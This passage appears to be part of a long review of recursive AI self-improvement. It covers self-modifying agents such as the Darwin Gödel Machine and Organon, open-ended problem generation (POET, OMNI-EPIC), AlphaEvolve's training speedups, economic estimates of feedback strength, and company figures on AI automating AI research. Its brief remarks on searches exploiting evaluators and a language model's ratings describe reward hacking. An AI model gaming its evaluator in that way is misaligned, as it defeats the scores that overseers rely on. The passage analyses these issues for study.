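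The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. The lead over the hand-adapted system is not statistically significant on either task. Hyperagents did no better in programming, where the original diagnosis step already fits. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, compared with 14.2 to 30.7 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An editable meta agent seems mainly to save people the work of adapting the system to a new field.

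The main experiments still used a fixed rule for choosing parents. Dream-RSI, another system from 2026, instead keeps the agent fixed and improves the policy for exploring by replaying records of earlier searches.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed at Huawei, lets one agent run an evolutionary search on a single problem and change the search while it is under way. The agent decides how many candidates to try before the next review. At the review it can change how it selects parents, what it remembers, which tools it has and how it instructs its helpers. For example, if most attempts have gone into one family of programs with little improvement, the agent might write a tool that measures this and then change the selection rule to favour neglected families. It can undo revisions that don't help and change how it judges them. The only things it cannot change are the official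 evaluator and the total number of attempts.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks. On ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench Lite, its average score on held-out cases was 20.5 per cent higher than that of EvoX, which can evolve only its search strategy. Organon also did best on three of four tasks of speeding up programs for graphics processors.

These held-out cases are new inputs for the same problem, so they show that the final programs work, but not that Organon would search better on the next problem. The comparison with EvoX also doesn't isolate the benefit of self-revision. Organon assigns each attempt to a helper agent with its own workspace and tools, so one attempt may involve much more work than a single edit in an ordinary evolutionary search. Gideoni and colleagues had already beaten ShinkaEvolve on most of these ten problems with independent sampling, so beating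 other evolutionary systems is a fairly weak test.

### Whether improvement speeds up

Self-improvement accelerates only if each generation finds improvements faster than the last, or finds larger ones. A rising score doesn't show acceleration by itself, because an ordinary search with a fixed modifier also produces one.

*Hyperagents* reports the most direct test so far. The researchers stopped a meta agent from changing itself and gave it 50 iterations to improve a task agent in a field it had not seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent produced a median gain of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards produced a substantial gain, nearly all of which came from the meta agent rather than the task agent carried over with it. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed little benefit from their earlier evolution.

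This is evidence that the system became better at making improvements, and that the skill carried over to another field. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the task agent again scored zero at the start for not using the required format, and a meta agent that had already learned to fix such problems would have an immediate advantage. The test also compares only an initial agent with an evolved one. To show acceleration, the gain from 50 iterations would have to keep growing over many generations, at equal cost. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

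The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving after the version with a fixed modifier had slowed down, but it ran for only 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would keep producing gains. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of child agents worked, compared with 32.5 per cent in the fixed-modifier version, so it got about 1.6 times as many usable agents from the same number of iterations. Progress would still slow down, even with a better modifier, if good changes to the scaffold became more than 1.6 times as rare once the agent had made the obvious ones.

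An unchanging model also limits how much a better scaffold can help, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own system. On Polyglot, using a better model improved results more than 80 iterations of self-modification did. Gains from the scaffold could keep accelerating only if the agent also improved the model, which none of these systems does.

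## Whether a search can set its own problems

An agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can change how it works, but people still choose the problems it works on. Even Organon, which can rewrite almost everything else about its search, has to keep the starting program, the official evaluator and the total number of attempts it was given. Scientists have more freedom, because answering one question usually raises others and they can choose which to pursue. Some researchers think an AI system needs the same freedom to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps making discoveries indefinitely.

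### A definition and three tests

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs, proofs or designs. The observer has seen the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The sequence is novel if, for every t and T, a still later artifact T′ is harder to predict:

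ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T) for some T′ > T.

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is novel and learnable. The observer chooses which features to predict, but must do so without knowing anything about the system.

A search that has reached its optimum fails the test of novelty because an observer can predict its best score from then on. No 11×21 grid of the kind that Bhan and colleagues studied can hold more than 116 ones, so once a search finds a grid with 116, its best score stays there.

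Random output also fails, although it never repeats itself for long. The best prediction for a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6, and the hundredth roll is as hard to predict as the tenth. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows only static. If someone keeps switching it to random channels, each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

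Human science meets the definition, at least roughly. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising. The literal definition would disqualify a laboratory for a single misleading paper, so Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker version in which extra history only rarely makes predictions worse. Science also meets the definition only as long as people can follow it. A series of proofs like the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be novel to mathematicians but not learnable, if reading one proof did not prepare them for the next.

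The definition doesn't require a system to choose its own problems. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which played only Go, as open-ended for human experts, because its strategies kept surprising them and they could learn from it. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would learn nothing. A rich enough fixed problem can therefore keep a search going for a long time, but probably not forever. The agent AdA trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, and its novelty began to level off after about a month.

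### The limits of a fixed formulation

Packing 26 circles is a much smaller problem than Go. The best systems' results now differ only in the fourth decimal place or beyond, so the next improvement will almost certainly be tiny. The search can still produce unfamiliar programs, but it can't choose a more worthwhile question.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, which compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple sampling methods, calls this a "confined" form of open-endedness. Its example is the uncertainty inequality, one of AlphaEvolve's original problems. The inequality concerns a symmetric function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Neither may be positive at zero, and each must have a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of the two distances can't fall below some unknown constant C. Any suitable function gives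 an upper bound on C, so the aim is to find one with a small product.

Nobody can search all functions, so the mathematicians who set up the problem restricted it to the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) × e^(−πx²),

where each H is a standard polynomial of the degree shown, evaluated at √(2π)x, and the search chooses the coefficients α. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, which leaves only one distance to minimise. The mathematicians had found a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all lowered it to 0.3521. Since four different searches stopped at the same value, functions of this form probably can't do much better.

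Gideoni and colleagues then made two changes by hand. They added four terms, up to H₂₈, so that the formula could describe more functions, and they rescaled the polynomials. In the usual scaling, the leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ, which is 4,096 for H₁₂ but about 268 million for H₂₈, and calculations with numbers that large become unstable. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the result by 0.0039, roughly twenty times the improvement from searching within the old formulation.

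*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* also reports the reverse experiment. Erdős's minimum overlap problem normally allows step functions with any number of steps. When the researchers limited the functions to ten steps, every method got 0.3824, worse than the 0.3810 to 0.3812 reached without the limit.

A search within the old formulation could not have found the functions behind the new bound, because that formulation excluded them. The experiment shows how much the formulation matters, but not that only people can improve one. Adding more terms is a fairly obvious idea, and a language model free to edit the formulation might well have suggested it.

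Some evidence suggests that agents rarely go beyond known methods even when they have more freedom. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions that agents produced for tasks in AI research and development, all of them set by people. Most solutions combined established techniques, and few were genuinely novel. In those few, the agent had noticed something specific to the task and used familiar components in an unusual way. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the solutions, and the paper warns that the finding may not extend to more open-ended scientific work.

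### An argument with a missing premise

A short argument suggests that searches could overcome this limit:

1. A problem's formulation and its evaluator are programs.
2. A search can evolve programs.
3. So a search can evolve formulations and evaluators.

Both premises are true of the problems that systems like AlphaEvolve work on. But an evolutionary search also needs a score to choose between programs, so the argument needs the further premise that a program can score how good a problem is.

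This premise can hold for a new formulation of an old question. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on the same constant C, whatever formula produced it. An outer search could propose formulations, run a short inner search with each, and rank them by the resulting bounds. A fixed program would have to calculate those bounds, because if each formulation came with its own scoring method, one could rank first simply because its score measured something easier.

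A new question has no such score. Suppose a system that has finished packing 26 circles in a square proposes packing 27, then 28, then 26 in a square with sides of 1.01. An evaluator could check every answer exactly, and each would be a number nobody had calculated before, but hardly anyone would care. Rewarding the system for problems that get solved would favour trivial ones, rewarding it for problems that go unsolved would favour impossible ones, and most problems of the right difficulty would still be dull.

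### Problems that evolve with their solvers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) proposed a score for difficulty. Their system, POET, evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker and improves with practice.

Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, where 230 counts as full success, POET makes altered copies of the course, for instance with wider gaps. It drops copies that look too hard (a score below 50) or too easy (above 300), and from the rest it keeps those least like the courses it already has. It also regularly tries agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's current agent if another does better, since a way of walking learned on rough ground may also help with stumps.

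To test whether this history mattered, the researchers used the same optimisation method to train new agents from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Training on a planned series of courses that gradually approached the target worked for some easier targets but failed on the harder ones. POET's agents had therefore learned skills from its self-made problems that agents could not learn through either kind of direct training.

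However, people had chosen which five properties of a course could vary, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and had set a maximum for each. POET was therefore bound to run out of new courses.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, removed part of this limit by generating the terrain with a small evolving network that can in theory produce any landscape. They also replaced the hand-written measure of how much two courses differ with one based on whether the agents rank differently on them. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps, so the two courses count as different problems.

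The researchers measured whether novelty lasted by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents evolved up to that point and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn, and they expect the count to flatten eventually because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

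The count comes from the agents' own performance. It is good evidence that the later courses still posed problems the agents had to learn to solve, but it doesn't show that people would have kept finding the courses interesting.

### Language models as judges of interest

A problem can be new and of the right difficulty and still be pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps learning to rearrange silverware in slightly different ways. They therefore used a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, reasoning that its training data included a vast amount of human writing about what is interesting and what is boring.

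One of their tests used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 interesting tasks and mixed them with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. An agent that practised tasks at random would spend only about 1.3 per cent of its time on the interesting ones. Choosing tasks on which the agent is improving removes most of the extremely hard ones but not the boring ones. OMNI also uses GPT-3 to label boring tasks and multiplies their weight by 0.001. If the agent were improving equally fast on all 105 easier tasks, the interesting ones would get 14 per cent of the practice without GPT-3's labels and over 99 per cent if every label were correct.

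Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by the agent's progress alone. But in Crafter the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, so the result shows that GPT-3's judgements broadly matched theirs on a list they had written. An open-ended search would depend on recognising worthwhile problems that nobody has thought of, which is much harder.

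*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) treats problems as programs. A language model takes earlier successes and failures as input and proposes a new task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the condition for ending an attempt. The system next compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if the model rates it uninteresting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, and a separate success detector checks whether the agent has completed it.

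In principle, this system could write any task that a computer can simulate. The first version used one physics simulator, and the main experiments used one robot with six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues say the system continuously came up with new and interesting challenges. Here too, a language model decided what was interesting, but this time a language model had also invented the tasks.

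Among more recent systems, The AI Scientist generates its own research ideas, and several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in its October 2026 release. Neither case has a measurement, like Enhanced POET's count, of whether self-chosen questions stay worthwhile over a long run.

### Whether the limit can be lifted

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that open-endedness is both necessary for superhuman AI and within reach. They define a superhuman system as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match, which they take to include making discoveries. They think a model is unlikely to learn to make discoveries from a fixed collection of human writing, because people rarely record neatly how ideas develop and because producing something new means responding to what already exists. A superhuman system would have to propose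 ideas, test them and learn from the results. They believe that language models supply a sense of what people find interesting, which earlier open-ended systems lacked, and that only a few steps may remain.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) similarly argues that a system trained on a finite set of challenges eventually has nothing more to learn from them, while an endless supply of new ones should help it cope with unfamiliar situations. POET's walkers are a small-scale example.

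The claim that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI depends on who is observing. A system whose discoveries no person could understand might be superhuman, but by this definition it would not be open-ended to human observers. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and consider such a system unsafe and of little use. Their claim is therefore more convincing as a description of the superhuman AI that people should want than of every kind that could exist. Mathematical work in 2026 also shows that a system can produce important results on questions that people posed long ago.

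Whether open-endedness is within reach depends mostly on how the search determines which problems are interesting. Zhang and colleagues explain that hand-written formulas for novelty fail because an agent can satisfy them with endless variations that look different but are trivial. They used language models to avoid this. But a search that selects for a model's ratings can exploit them as it would a formula, and over thousands of proposals it will tend to find dull problems that the model overrates. Exploits of the evaluator in transaction scheduling spread in the same way, even though that evaluator measured something real.

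The judge might also run out of new things to recognise. Hughes and colleagues argue that the output of a model trained on fixed data can't stay novel forever to anyone who has learned to predict that data. This doesn't rule out a fixed judge, which only has to recognise novelty, not produce it. An editor whose taste never changes can still pick good new books for decades. But a judge trained on earlier writing is more likely to undervalue discoveries that change what people consider interesting. Retraining it on people's reactions would help, but then people would again be supplying part of the judgement.

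*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) identifies the main gap in existing systems as the lack of a general way for a system to invent its own criteria for what counts as novel, solvable or interesting, and then check that those criteria are good. POET and related systems do not assume a fixed task, but their designers still largely specify these criteria. Inventing criteria may be easier than checking them, since EURISKO could already revise its own but needed a person to throw out the bad ones.

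People also seem to help keep today's agents original. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied people who run AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, where posts tend to become increasingly alike. The agents that stayed most novel belonged to users who valued novelty for its own sake. One of these users wanted to see whether his system could "stably generate even like a little bit of novelty on its own". The interviews covered few people and can't show that the users' attention caused the difference, but they fit the view that a person was still deciding what counted as new.

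## Whether discoveries speed up the next round of AI development

AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Training involves multiplying large matrices. A low-level routine called a kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and well-chosen blocks keep the chip calculating instead of waiting for data. The best blocks depend on the chip, the matrix sizes and the surrounding operations. Engineers therefore either ran a new search for every size or spent months writing a rule by hand.

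AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks in a kernel used to train Gemini. It scored candidate rules by the kernel's running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the evolved rule than with one designed by experts, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

These two figures imply that the kernel took about 5 per cent of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 81 per cent of its former time, and that 19 per cent saving equalled 1 per cent of total training time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent.

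The saving in engineers' time may matter more. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the kernel from several months of dedicated work to days, which freed the engineers to work on other parts of the system.

AlphaEvolve's other improvements to Google's AI infrastructure contribute less directly to the next model. It made an attention kernel 32 per cent faster, and the steps before and after it 15 per cent faster. But Google was already running the model that uses this kernel at large scale, so the speedup reduces the computing time needed to run a finished model. Like the scheduling rule for Google's data centres, it could free some computing for research, though Novikov and colleagues don't say that it has.

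AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Later-stage design tools independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called these gains moderate and said that improvements took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. Their May 2026 list describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months. The list gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and no figure for how much AlphaEvolve sped up the new chips. The 1 per cent is therefore still the clearest measurement of the link.

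### When one gain leads to another

A simple model shows what recursive self-improvement needs in order to keep growing. Suppose that a gain of size g makes possible a further gain of λg, which makes possible one of λ²g, and so on. If λ is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

g + λg + λ²g + … = g/(1 − λ).

If λ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The Gemini kernel illustrates the first case. Suppose that each faster kernel enabled AlphaEvolve to make it another 23 per cent faster. The kernel would take up less of the training time after every round, so each saving would be only 0.81 times the one before. The savings would be 1 per cent of the original training time, then 0.81, then 0.66, and they would add up to about 5.3 per cent, the kernel's original share of training time. Even if the improvements continued forever, those after the first dozen would save very little.

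Now suppose that λ is 1.1, so that a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI research leads to a further gain of 1.1 per cent, then 1.21 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to about 16 per cent after ten rounds and about 1,160 per cent after fifty.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After three rounds, the total is 3.3 per cent if λ is 1.1 and 2.7 per cent if it is 0.9, although in the second case the total can never exceed 10 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, called a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. According to that paper, an AI system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid below it.

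The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four, but AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence about whether discoveries speed up the next round of AI development.

The simple model leaves out several things that could keep λ low. Agents that propose twice as many experiments gain little without extra processors to run them. Experiments and training runs also take time. If each round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, even with λ at 1.1.

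Ideas may also become harder to find, in which case λ falls as research advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. In their main model, more capable AI adds to the research effort, the extra effort produces better algorithms, and these make AI more capable. They asked whether this loop could keep accelerating progress if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing.

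They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much training computation to reach the same capability. The loop then works like this:

1. On past trends, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
2. Those 0.065 points raise the research effort by some amount, which is the main unknown.
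3. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort should eventually yield about 1 per cent more efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if the 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

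Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. In the simple model, λ would then be about 0.6, so a 1 per cent gain would eventually grow to about 2.5 per cent.

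The true figure may well be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold rise is very likely an overestimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. If doubling is the upper limit, the same calculation gives at most about 4 per cent per point, and λ is below 0.3.

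However, other inputs could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. With research effort growing as before, that would more than double the return on research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent.

The 9 per cent figure is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think that each additional point now contributes more than it used to, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

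Two of the nine work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, they call the estimate very loose and a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If a kernel already runs at half of its chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on parts of AI development that are harder to automate, such as designing new types of model. AI could also get much better at tasks with quick, reliable checks while improving more slowly at less clearly defined work. However, the main model leaves out money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing, and this could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not.

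### What the AI companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. The main sources are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Anthropic's automation index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Every figure in the table is self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | How the company got it |
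|---|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | ratings by Claude models |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) | timed runs |
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | low single digits, in per cent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | company records |
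| Staff output with Claude, relative to no AI | not given | about 4 times (March 2026) | median estimate of 130 employees |
| Claude's next research step better than a person's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | judgement by a Claude model |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) | usage records |

For the index, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, including messages between employees. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not reach the highest level, full autonomy, in any of the work measured.

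A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as noise, but models rated the work of closely related models, and outsiders can't check the records. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore report a rapidly rising index without its research having doubled in speed.

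The training-code task is the most objective of these measures. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

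This is good evidence that newer models are much better at the kind of work that AlphaEvolve did on the Gemini kernel, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The test code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, since one person can make it four times as fast in a day. Experts had already tuned the Gemini kernel, and AlphaEvolve made it only 23 per cent faster.

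Anthropic's figures for code and output are harder to interpret. Its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also expects the true gain in output in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate survey answers about such gains. METR also criticises Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI research could speed up considerably before it is fully automated.

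The comparison of research steps tests judgement, which people still mostly provide. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Claude won 64 per cent of the comparisons, up from 51 per cent five months earlier. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because picking moments when people went wrong makes it easier for a model to win. The rise does suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, although another Claude model decided who had won.

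OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", a target it had set the year before. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

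The figure of 3.1 agent workdays counts the hours agents run, whether or not the work is useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Willison (2026), a software developer, estimates from OpenAI's chart that the June figure was about $150. This spending is a sign that researchers find the agents useful, but OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

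### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents researched a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which will matter if people one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

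The agents designed all the experiments themselves, which goes well beyond speeding up a given piece of code. They had far more working time than the two people, perhaps ten times as much if each person worked 40 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to measure their progress. The agents whose two papers the original researchers rejected had no such score.

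The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, possibly because of overfitting to the experiment. The agents' method would have to work on large models too to contribute to the next round of AI development.

### Reasons to expect an acceleration, or not

Anthropic argues that AI development is likely to accelerate. It says that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this, in Anthropic's view, so each person could direct far more work than before, even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. Anthropic adds that Claude may also get better at choosing directions, as it has at other skills.

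Such workforces are growing quickly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

The heads of these companies also take the possibility seriously. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI's chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). They can see internal results that outsiders can't, so their concern is some evidence for the possibility, but it doesn't show how large λ is.

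The sceptical case is that AI speeds up the easiest parts of research, and the harder parts then limit overall progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. It may pick many apples on its first day, but once the low ones are gone, the harvest depends on people with ladders. If new models reach only slightly higher, each will succeed briefly and then stall.

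Anthropic has already run into such a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the constraint, because people can't read it as quickly as Claude writes it. The effect of such limits depends on how much of the work they cover. If people's decisions take up 5 per cent of research time and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can still go 20 times as fast. If waiting for experiments takes up another 50 per cent and can't be shortened, research can't go even twice as fast.

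Some evidence suggests that computing power constrains AI research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and the number of processors assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments with other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so researchers evidently had many other experiments waiting. Agents that propose more experiments would lengthen the queue, although they could also help by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing each one needs, as AlphaEvolve did with the kernel.

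An AI system could build its successor without help and still take as long as people do, so a high forecast for automation can be consistent with a low one for acceleration. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. For a group of forecasters with strong track records, the figure was 8 per cent.

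The best way to test the two views against each other would be to measure how much each new model speeds up research when computing stays fixed. A company could randomly assign some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group improves the efficiency of its algorithms. Dividing the result by the difference between the models' scores on the capabilities index would give a figure that could replace the survey-based one of 9 per cent. Sceptics would expect this figure to level off or fall as the easy improvements run out. If it kept rising over several generations of models and stayed above the threshold, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

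Estimating the threshold also requires better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on spending on AI agents. Because a randomised trial would be expensive, they suggest also asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.
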